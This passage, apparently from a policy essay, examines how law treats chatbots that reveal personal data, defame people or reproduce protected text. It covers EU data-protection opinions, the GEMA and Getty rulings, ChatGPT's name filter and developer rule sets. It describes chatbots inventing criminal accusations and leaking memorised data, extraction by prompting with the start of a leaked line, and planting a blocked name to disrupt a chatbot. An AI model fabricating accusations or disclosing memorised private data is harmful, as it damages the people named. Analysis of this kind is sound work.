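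Another complaint against OpenAI was resolved, and it gives some idea of what a person can expect to get. In June 2023 someone asked the company for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used to train any model. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training data is not indexed by person. OpenAI said it can search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this will not find everything about a person. It found no instance of this person's address, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

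The complainant did not reply to the regulator's last letter, so the Commission treated the matter as resolved in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. It did not rule on whether OpenAI's answer was legally sufficient. If Brack received the same promise, a search for her email address would miss the trial report, which mentions only her name. A search for her name would find the report, but also documents about any other Ottilie Brack. Either way, the filter would help only with later models, not the existing one.

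### Whether parameters are personal data

Regulators disagree about whether erasure rights apply to the existing model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that they do not, because a language model stores no personal data.

The Hamburg argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software splits text before training. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model does not store the name itself. Training only records how strongly each fragment tends to follow others in various contexts, so the link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects German spelling, not a fact about a particular woman. Unlike tokens, the paper argues, the IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has found to be personal data each point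 to a specific person or that person's property.

The Hamburg authority knows that researchers have recovered personal information from models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. European case law counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and may be a crime in Germany if it involves breaking through technical safeguards. The attacker also needs the original training data to tell a memorised fact from a hallucination. In one experiment the queries cost only $200, but the researchers compared the results with nine terabytes of text.

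Binns and Edwards take the opposite view. In *Algorithms that remember*, a 2018 paper with Michael Veale, they had already argued that some models could legally count as personal data, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model. They consider erasure and rectification more promising for victims than libel law, although they acknowledge that researchers are still working out whether developers can technically comply.

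The point about fragments is the weakest part of the Hamburg authority's argument. An ordinary text file also stores "Mia Müller" as numbers that mean nothing individually, yet nobody doubts that a file of names and addresses is personal data. The important question is whether someone can get the information back out. The authority's claim about verification is also doubtful, because a person who gets Brack's mobile number from a chatbot can check it by ringing it and does not need nine terabytes of text. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner seems less convinced than Hamburg that models hold no personal data. The commissioner stated in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

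The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted a middle position in December 2024 after Ireland asked it for an opinion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original text, and this includes inaccurate information that the model has inferred statistically. A regulator has to examine each model. It may treat one as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

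- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The regulator considers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must support its claim with documentation. Under the opinion, some models clearly fail, including one designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training.

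A model that completes the line from the customer list with Brack's number nine times out of ten would probably also fail, provided someone could plausibly type the start of that line. The case is harder if the number emerges only after millions of specialised queries. The result may also depend on how the developer releases the model, because a company that runs it on its own computers can add a filter, but anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without one.

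These positions lead to different answers if Brack demands the erasure of her number:

- **Hamburg:** she can make the company that runs the chatbot stop giving out the number, and an output filter would be enough. The developer must also respect her rights in the data it uses for training, but the model itself can stay as it is.
- **Binns and Edwards:** if the parameters contain the number, they are personal data too, and a filter only hides it. The developer would have to change the model by retraining it or by unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.
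- **EDPB:** the regulator first checks whether anyone can realistically obtain the number. If so, it chooses a proportionate remedy, which can range from a fine or the deletion of some training data to the deletion of the whole model.

The EDPB approach seems the most sensible because it depends on whether someone could extract personal data from the model, which is what affects Brack. However, neither she nor the developer can know the answer in advance, and a model that passes this year may fail next year if someone invents a better attack. Under the opinion, regulators should weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of a remedy. On those criteria, thousands of patients' diagnoses might justify destroying a large model, but one telephone number hardly would.

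All sides agree that data protection rights apply to a chatbot's outputs. The Hamburg paper concludes that a person who enters her own name into a chatbot and gets false information can ask for rectification and, where the grounds exist, erasure. So Holmen's right to complain about the murder story does not depend on whether the model's parameters contain personal data. That question does affect whether blocking the story is enough.

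California settled part of the same question in 2024, when it amended its consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the state's right to deletion is narrower than the European one, because it covers only information that a business collected from the person, and most training text comes from elsewhere.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

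The European rules may change soon, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its definition, information would be personal data for a company only if that company was likely to be able to identify the person. A developer could have argued that it has no realistic way to identify the people in a huge collection of scraped text. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the definition would encourage companies to look for loopholes.

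EU governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would add an article expressly letting companies rely on a "legitimate interest" to use personal data for developing and running AI, without asking for consent. Many developers already claim this basis, but it is legally contested.

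KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) is much more pessimistic about the same text. The group believes that the text would presume the company's interest to be stronger, and that the promised safeguards already apply.

The governments' text also has a rule for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in training data unintentionally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Blocking would therefore be an acceptable fallback for sensitive data, and it is roughly what OpenAI offered in the dispute over the date of birth. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in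 February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the governments.

### Whether a model holds a copy

Copyright law raises a similar question about a model's parameters. A copyright owner can object when a chatbot prints a protected text, but might also argue that the model itself is an illegal copy, even if it never prints the text. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite conclusions on the second argument within a week of each other.

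GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users, who write the prompts, are responsible for the answers.

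Munich Regional Court I, which later ruled on Google's AI Overviews, decided in favour of GEMA on 11 November 2025. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had memorised them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. European law forbids unauthorised reproduction "by any means and in any form". The judges held that this covers a text fixed in a model's parameters as probabilities, as long as someone can make it perceptible again by technical means. Hamburg's reasoning about fragments would hardly have met this test, although that debate concerns a different legal question.

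OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which permits copying to analyse large amounts of text. The judges accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data. They did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a song is not analysing it. They also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because the users had asked only simple questions. The court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by falsely attributing garbled lyrics to them. The judgment was open to appeal.

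The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the images that users generated, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the downloadable model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing for business purposes.

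Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of parameters, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. Training on Getty's photographs had influenced Stable Diffusion's parameters, but the parameters had never stored the photographs, so they were not an infringing copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

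The difference is due more to the evidence than to the law. GEMA could show the judges that ChatGPT reproduced its lyrics. Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide how the law would treat a model that had memorised some of them. Stable Diffusion is also too small to store all its training images. An early version was about four gigabytes and was trained on roughly two billion images, which leaves about two bytes per image, when a single uncompressed colour pixel normally takes three. This average does not rule out a copy of one picture that appeared in the training data hundreds of times, the way a famous song's lyrics appear on hundreds of websites.

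In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American judge William Alsup assumed in June 2025 that Anthropic's language models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still held that training on the books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. The authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic used filters to prevent this. Alsup added that the case would have been different if infringing text had reached users. Under his reasoning, a developer with a good output filter is therefore in a much stronger position than in Munich, where GEMA won separately over the copies in the model and the copies in the answers.

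### Trade secrets

A trade secret can cease to exist once it is disclosed, whereas leaked personal data is still personal data and a published song is still under copyright. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection ends once people in the relevant trade generally know the information or can easily find it, even if the person who first revealed it broke the law. The owner can still sue that person for damages, but cannot stop a competitor who learned the information innocently from public sources from using it.

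A model could therefore destroy a secret, but a single disclosure would not necessarily do so. If a chatbot gives part of a manufacturer's formula to a student who does not recognise it, the manufacturer's competitors still do not know it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a dispute about software for unlocking DVDs, a California appeal court considered that information published on the internet may remain secret if the publication is so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from the information do not learn it. The software in that case had already spread too widely to remain secret.

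It is unclear how a court would apply this to a model that reveals a formula only in response to an unusual prompt. The manufacturer could argue that nobody would find the formula without already knowing what to look for. Hallucination would support this argument, since a competitor who asks for the formula may get several believable versions and would have to test each one in a laboratory. The argument weakens if a simple question reliably produces the right formula, or if someone posts the formula online.

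How the secret got into the training data also matters. If it was already on a public website, like the customer list with Brack's number, the shop may have lost its protection before training began. If an employee typed it into a chatbot whose terms allow the developer to train on conversations, a court may ask whether the employer had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A clear company policy and a business account that keeps conversations out of training would help the employer. The strongest claim would be against a developer that knowingly trained on stolen files.

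A developer that collected the secret innocently is not liable under the European directive until it knows, or ought to know, that someone had disclosed the information unlawfully. A specific complaint can provide this knowledge, much as it does in defamation. Even then, a court can order the developer to pay compensation instead of removing the information, if removal would harm the developer disproportionately and money is a reasonable substitute. Developers would presumably ask for this if the alternative were retraining a large model.

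Documented cases are scarce, and none clearly shows a model disclosing a secret from its training data. In January 2023, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because she had seen answers that closely matched existing material. Text that employees had entered into ChatGPT is an unlikely source, since the tool had been public for less than two months and its training data predated its release. A few months later, Korean media reported that Samsung engineers had pasted source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT. Samsung then restricted such tools, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT passed the code to another user.

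The lack of cases is weak evidence that such disclosures do not happen. To sue, a company would have to discover that a stranger had received its secret in a private conversation, and then show that the model had not guessed it or found it on the web. The company would also have reason to keep quiet, since competitors could learn from a public lawsuit where to look.

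## Whether a model should be barred from naming real people

To avoid complaints about defamation and private information, a developer could stop its model from naming anyone. The sentence "a pharmacist stole prescription drugs" damages no particular pharmacist, and a mobile number is much less useful to a stranger who does not know whose it is. The developer would not have to decide whether an accusation was true or a fact was private.

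OpenAI has tried barring ChatGPT from naming a handful of people, using a filter that cuts off an answer whenever a listed name appears in it. OpenAI did not announce the filter, so users and journalists had to test it to learn what it did.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. It did the same when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. People soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor; Jonathan Zittrain, who studies internet governance at Harvard; David Faber, a television presenter; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert.

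Hood's block was the oldest known. He had exposed corporate misconduct as a whistleblower, but ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. The block also stopped true statements about him.

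Law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. A model with fewer than five real cases to draw on could satisfy that request only by inventing some. ChatGPT answered that a former student at Georgetown University had accused Turley, also a law professor, of harassing her on a trip to Alaska, and it quoted a *Washington Post* article from March 2018. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) points out that he never taught at Georgetown or took students to Alaska, and that the article does not exist. When the newspaper investigated, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the accusation. Turley did not sue. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) adds that he assumed OpenAI would correct the problem, and that the company never contacted him.

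OpenAI publicly explained only the Mayer block. It told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and by 3 December ChatGPT could write it again. Explanations for the other blocks are inferences. Hood and Turley had both complained, and Scorza had described on social media how to use European data-protection law to make OpenAI delete his data. But Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* notes that Zittrain had made no complaint and that nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list. Ars Technica also found that ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, so a lawsuit did not automatically lead to a block.

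Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, insists that the reason is known. He says the filter began with Hood and exists to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people, and that OpenAI reads his articles and has not disputed this. Silence from a company facing lawsuits is weak confirmation, and his account fits Hood's case much better than Zittrain's.

It is unclear which David Mayer the tool had flagged. Reddit users suspected an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune, without evidence. A more likely candidate is a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* links to a *New York Times* story about his last years, when he suffered because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name. If the watch list was also behind the ChatGPT block, two separate systems wrongly matched the professor to the rebel.

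The blocks affected only the ChatGPT apps. The names caused no errors when other companies' software sent prompts to OpenAI's models through a programming interface. This suggests that the list was part of the app and that OpenAI had not changed the model to remove the false stories. A company that built its own chatbot on the same model would have needed its own filter. Russell and his colleagues wanted their red lines to require more than this kind of filter.

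The blocks lasted at least into 2025. The conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) found in April that ChatGPT still could not answer "Who is Jonathan Turley?" In May the cartoonist Ted Rall reported that he was blocked too. He had written a newspaper article in 2023 saying that ChatGPT had libelled him. According to Rall's *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, the chatbot had invented a reporting trip to Uganda, among other things. His seems to be the last dated report of a block, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them in late 2026.

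### How a name filter fails

ChatGPT's name filter evidently checked the answer, and may also have checked the question. The prompt "reyam divad" did not contain the forbidden name, but the answer would have. Zittrain likewise observed that a question "for which my name is the answer" was enough to break ChatGPT, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs.

The filter matches the letters of a name, which many people may share. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who cannot get help sorting a class list because one pupil has that name. Documents with more names are more likely to be blocked. If each name had a one in a thousand chance of being blocked, a class list of 30 names would fail about 3% of the time, and a staff directory of 500 names about 39%.

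A filter that matches only "Jonathan Turley" misses "Professor Turley", while one that matches "Turley" blocks everyone with that surname. The developer could require a second clue, such as the name of his university, but an answer that invents a career for him at Georgetown might not mention his real university. Entrepreneur found that after OpenAI lifted the Mayer block, ChatGPT said the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. This is a better response to an ambiguous name than an error message, but the model could still confuse two people later in the conversation.

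A description can also identify someone without naming him. Robby Starbuck, the activist who is suing Google, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claims that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Meta eventually made the chatbot answer written questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Starbuck then asked who had changed the diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. The chatbot named him, and in its next answer repeated the accusation about the Capitol. He says the voice version had no such block and added the false claim that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

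These are Starbuck's allegations, but Meta conceded the main point. Meta executive Joel Kaplan apologised that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem", and within days the chatbot was answering simple questions about Starbuck again, Deseret News (2025) reported.

An output filter on names can fail completely against attempts to extract training data. When a user types the start of the line from the leaked customer list, the prompt already contains Ottilie Brack's name. The model only has to supply her mobile number, so a filter that looks for "Ottilie Brack" in the answer finds nothing. Checking prompts as well would block this request, but it would also block a colleague's request for help with a letter to her.

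Outsiders can also exploit a blocked name to disrupt a chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have understood why. Ars Technica suggests that a website owner could add a forbidden name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. A company could do the same to contract terms that it doesn't want ChatGPT to summarise for customers.

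Finally, the block itself can damage a reputation. Starbuck complains that an error message makes people wonder what he did to deserve it. The block on "David Mayer" led to this kind of speculation in five threads on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. A neutral explanation would do less harm than an unexplained error, but users would still see that the company treated this person differently.

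### For and against a ban

The best argument for banning names is that anyone can check compliance. A tester with a list of names can count how many appear in a model's answers without checking whether the answers are true. Blocking a list of names is also probably the developer's cheapest response to legal threats, as Techdirt acknowledges while criticising the practice.

A general ban would also protect private people such as Brack, who may never learn of a false accusation or may be unable to afford a lawsuit. The public would lose very little in her case, since few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot about a pharmacist they have never met.

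The case of the journalist Martin Bernklau shows how much harm a ban could prevent. He had reported on criminal trials in Germany for decades, and Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described him as a child molester, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler of widows. It also gave out his address and telephone number and offered directions to his home. Prosecutors rejected his complaint because they could not identify any person as the author. Microsoft promised a Bavarian data-protection official that it would delete the false content, but Futurism quotes Bernklau as saying that this "only lasted three days". Afterwards Copilot seemed to block his name altogether, which was crude but may well have been better for him than no block.

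A ban on all names would make a model useless for much ordinary work, such as drafting letters, taking minutes, building family trees and sorting class lists. The user already knows the names in these tasks, so removing them would protect nobody. The ban's scope would also be unclear, because the developer would have to decide whether it covers Parkinson's disease, the Ford Motor Company and fictional characters who share a name with a real person.

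A ban would do more harm to history and journalism. A model could not name the officials convicted of bribery in a given country, which would mainly benefit those officials. It also could not tell Hood's story, including how he exposed wrongdoing. A ban would help mostly by preventing false statements about living people, but it would also block true statements and any mention of people who died centuries ago.

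Turley asks whether people have a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, and admits that no American precedent supports the first. Such a right would be awkward to enforce, since a court would have to order a private company to talk about someone. OpenAI can leave Turley out of its product because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, but a law that forbade chatbots to name people would probably not survive in an American court.

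Rall compares his block to Stalin's removal of dissidents from photographs, which is an exaggeration, since by his own estimate 99% of searches could still find him. He argues more convincingly that if a company can hide people who complain about it, others may decide not to complain. He and Turley had both criticised ChatGPT in national newspapers. Turley doubts that OpenAI was retaliating, and his view is supported by the fact that Walters was not blocked while suing the company. MRC Free Speech America suspects political bias, but its test compared Turley with only one other person, and Zittrain and Faber do not obviously fit that theory. OpenAI could have dispelled these suspicions by publishing its criteria.

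A filter that blocks a person's name can also lead a model to give a wrong name when the blocked one is the correct answer. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, Rall says that when users asked who had won one of his prizes or written one of his books, ChatGPT either refused or gave a false answer.

### Four possible scopes

A narrower ban might keep some of the protection with fewer drawbacks. The table applies four versions to the same cases, assuming each filter works as intended.

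| Who may not be named | Brack's invented conviction | The invented accusation against Turley | A teacher's class list | A minister's real bribery conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Stopped | Stopped | Fails | Suppressed |
| Private people only | Stopped | Not stopped, as he is a public figure | Fails | Reported |
| People who have asked | Stopped only if she had already asked | Stopped once he asks | Works, unless a pupil shares a blocked name | Suppressed if the minister asks |
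| Anyone, in sensitive contexts such as crime | Stopped | Stopped | Works | Suppressed |

Exempting names that the user has already typed would let the model handle the class list in the first two rows, but it would also let the model answer "Who is Ottilie Brack?" by inventing a criminal conviction. The exemption would have to cover only tasks that rearrange the user's own text, and software would have to recognise those tasks.

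A ban limited to private people fits the law's usual distinction between public and private figures, and it does not restrict public debate. A sensible default might be for a model to treat a person as private, and decline to describe them, if its training data contains little about them. The model is also most likely to invent things about these people. This ban would have protected Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murdering his sons, but not Hood, Turley, Walters or Starbuck, who all had some public role. The boundary is also unstable, because a witness in a local trial may be well known for a week and then private again.

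Blocking only the names of people who ask respects their wishes and keeps the list short. However, most of the people in these disputes wanted accurate answers rather than no answers. Fortune (2024) identifies the public figure in noyb's complaint as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who wanted OpenAI to stop giving the wrong date of birth for him. Turley and Rall objected to being blocked. A request system would therefore have to offer correction as well as removal, verify who is asking, and let people reverse their choice. It would also need a reviewer to turn down the convicted minister's request. Even then, blocking the name "David Mayer" at one man's request would block it for everyone else who has it.

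A ban that applies only in sensitive contexts comes closest to addressing the real harm. A model could name Hood as a mayor but not connect his name with a crime. However, a filter would have to determine what each sentence is about, so the rule loses the simplicity that made a ban on names attractive. It also works badly for Hood, Bernklau and Brack, because an accurate account of any of them has to mention somebody else's wrongdoing. Allowing that account requires judging what the model claims about the person, not just whether it names them.

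Of the four, blocking on request is the easiest to defend as an emergency measure, if the developer explains the block and lifts it once the model gives accurate answers. It is also reasonable for a model to say little about unknown private people by default. Neither measure justifies a general ban on naming real people.

### Whether liability will silence answer engines

Developers might stop naming people even if no rule requires it. After the Munich judgment against Google, Manic predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (2026) that AI search products would become cautious and stop naming businesses they could easily confuse with others. He concedes that no platform has announced such a policy.

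Liability could plausibly give a search company a financial reason to avoid naming people and businesses. Suppose an answer about a small shop earns the company one cent, while one answer in 100,000 is false and costs €10,000 to settle. The expected cost is then ten cents per answer, so the company would save money by leaving the shop out. A famous company brings in more searches and is harder to confuse with another, so the search company would mainly leave out small firms and private people. The incentive depends on the liability rule, though. If the search company has to pay only when it ignores a complaint, it has little reason to avoid shops that have never complained.

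Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that liability encourages technology companies to build more trustworthy systems, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Companies could also improve answers only where they earn money and drop the rest.

The name blocks are the best evidence for Manic's prediction. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each appear to have responded to at least one complaint by suppressing a name. But the blocks covered only a few people, most of whom had already objected, and Meta soon reversed its block. Google's response in the Munich case is evidence against the prediction, since its revised overview still mentioned the publisher's shop. A better test would be to ask the same questions about several hundred small German firms every month and count how often the answers name them, with a comparison group in a country where the liability rules have not changed.

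## Writing a narrower rule

A rule narrower than a ban on names would forbid a model from falsely accusing Ottilie Brack but still let it mention her. The World Economic Forum's wording, "false and damaging portrayals", is narrower in this way, but a developer who adopted it would still have to decide what evidence is enough to call a statement false and whether jokes and novels count. Several developers have published their own rules, which differ on these questions and on how freely they allow exceptions.

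### What developers have published

The most detailed rules are in OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers cannot override a "root" rule, but even a hint in the conversation can override a "guideline".

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) made privacy a root rule. Its models had to withhold people's private or sensitive details, even if the details had already appeared on the internet or the request had a historical or informational purpose. A model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. It could list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, since they advertise to the public, but it could not collect the home addresses and credit card numbers of another company's staff.

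Respect for creators' rights was also a root rule, but a vaguer one, because the model had to respect those rights "while striving to be helpful to users". In the rule's example, the model declines to print the full lyrics of a song but offers to analyse its themes.

One exception to both rules let the model translate, summarise or correct text that the user had pasted in, because the user already had it. A title or a link was not enough, and the model was not to fill in missing parts. Someone who tries to extract Brack's mobile number by typing the beginning of a line from the leaked customer list has not supplied the number, so the exception would not let the model complete the line.

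OpenAI's section on restricted content, by contrast, had rules on privacy and creators' rights but none on false accusations. OpenAI listed inaccurate and damaging information about a person elsewhere, alongside wrong medication doses, as an example of an "execution error" that the model should try to avoid. A rule against abusing individuals was only a default that users could switch off, and it would not have covered a politely worded sentence about an invented conviction.

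The reason for the difference is practical. A model can recognise a telephone number, so it can follow an instruction to withhold one, but it can follow an instruction to withhold false statements only if it can tell which statements are false.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions such as "Why did Ottilie Brack go to prison?" On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so the approach to privacy has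 probably survived. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a rule about reputations, because difficult cases cause most of the disputes.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. The constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 has seven hard constraints, which no instruction or argument can override. They concern dangers such as mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse material, and none mentions defamation or private information. Claude is supposed to weigh privacy and creators' rights against the benefits of an answer, considering how likely and severe the harm would be. The constitution also sets a strict honesty standard, under which Claude should express no more confidence than the evidence supports. Stating an invented criminal conviction as fact would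 violate that standard even if it hurt nobody. The standard covers only sincere assertions, so it does not prevent Claude from writing satire at a user's request.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, first published in 2024, rule out factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but that list does not include reputation. A false story about a mayor taking bribes would presumably count because he could lose his salary, but a false story about an affair might damage only his reputation. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses forbids people from using its AI to violate others' privacy or intellectual property. That policy applies to users, so it does not help when a model includes someone's address in its answer to an innocent question.

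MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, wrote a list of hazards for testing chatbots, with categories for defamation, privacy and intellectual property. Meta built Llama Guard around this list. Llama Guard is a classifier that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe, and operators can use it to check any model's answers. Since the third version in 2024, its defamation category has covered responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation".

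This is the clearest definition of the four, but it leaves gaps. It excludes rumours that nobody can check, because they are not verifiably false. It also excludes companies, because they are not living persons, so it would not have protected the publishers who sued Google in Munich. The privacy category covers sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, which includes Brack's address but arguably not an embarrassing diagnosis. The intellectual-property category is too broad, because it covers anything that "may" violate somebody's rights.

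| Rules, and what they apply to | False and damaging claims | Private information | Protected text | Can usefulness outweigh the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 (its own models) | An error to reduce | Forbidden | The model must respect creators' rights | Not for privacy or creators' rights, except when the user supplies the text |
| Anthropic's constitution (Claude) | Contrary to the honesty standard | Weighed | Weighed | Yes, though honesty comes close to an absolute rule |
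| Google's guidelines (the Gemini app) | Forbidden if they could seriously harm health, safety or finances | Mainly a rule for users | Mainly a rule for users | Yes, for example in educational or artistic work |
| Llama Guard (any model an operator checks with it) | Forbidden if verifiably false and about a living person | Forbidden if it threatens someone's security | Forbidden if it may violate rights | No, but the operator decides what to do with a flagged answer |

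### Whether people and programs can apply the wording

A definition is clear enough for a red line if different people and programs reach the same verdict on the same answer. Meta warns in its Llama Guard documentation that assessing defamation and intellectual property may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and it suggests more complex systems for operators particularly concerned about them. A classifier can identify "Ottilie Brack was convicted of theft" as damaging, but it can't determine from the sentence alone whether the claim is false.

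In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower skill of applying a written policy to a given conversation. They used other models to generate 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten domains, including defamation, privacy and intellectual property. In one defamation scenario, the user wants help rewriting a police report that names people who have not been charged. Each conversation came with a policy, and the program being tested had to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

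The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total, and the hardest rewrote everything in an invented vocabulary. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with the harder ones and 12.9% with the hardest. These figures pool all ten domains, and newer models may do better.

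The scores exaggerate how often a program misjudges a single rule, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If mistakes were independent, a program that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get a list of 16 rules entirely right in only 52% of cases, and a list of 29 in 31%. Much of the drop between the two easier levels could therefore come from the longer list. A developer with one defamation rule and a few exceptions should see a much lower failure rate than the scores suggest. Still, a 4% error rate is high for a filter. If it applied equally to harmless answers, the filter would wrongly flag 40,000 of every million.

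Specialised classifiers did much better when given the rules separately. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to read a whole policy with exceptions, it found the exact list in 2.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the figure rose to 42.3%. The drawback is that the classifier has to run once for every rule.

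GPT-5.5's mistakes are useful to anyone drafting a defamation rule because it often reacted to keywords without checking who was making a claim or whether the chatbot had denied it. In one case, a rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author by writing a lot of text. The chatbot said that some people might argue this but that most academic guidelines forbid it, and GPT-5.5 flagged the answer anyway. In a sample of its errors where the conversation clearly settled whether the rule had been broken, 54% were of this type. A defamation filter that made the same mistake would block "police suspected Brack at first, but she was only a witness".

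GPT-5.5 also tended to overlook qualifiers. Under a rule against giving "exact" deletion deadlines for biometric data, it flagged the advice to "delete it after the event, perhaps". In a defamation policy, the important qualifiers would be words such as "alleged" and "acquitted".

How well people agree is less clear. Experts who reviewed a sample of the cases agreed with the benchmark's labels more than 90% of the time, but the researchers removed cases that the experts disputed or found ambiguous. They also did not measure how well people would do on the task. All the people and companies in the conversations are fictional, so nobody had to find out whether an accusation was true. The experiment is evidence that a program can often apply a definition once it has the facts, but a real case also requires finding the facts.

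Zhang and colleagues also had a checklist for their drafting, which excluded words such as "inappropriate", "excessive" and "reasonable" and required criteria on which two annotators would agree. Every exception had to state the rule it overrode, the condition that triggered it and the standard that applied instead. This is good advice but hard to follow for defamation, because courts ask what a reasonable reader would understand.

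### Satire, reviews, allegations and fiction

Satire is false on purpose. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Nobody could reasonably have taken it for fact. Under the same principle, a model could write absurd stories about politicians. The principle wouldn't cover a believable news report that a minister took €20,000 from a builder, even if the user asked for satire. Other readers will see the report without the request, so the rule has to apply to the text on its own.

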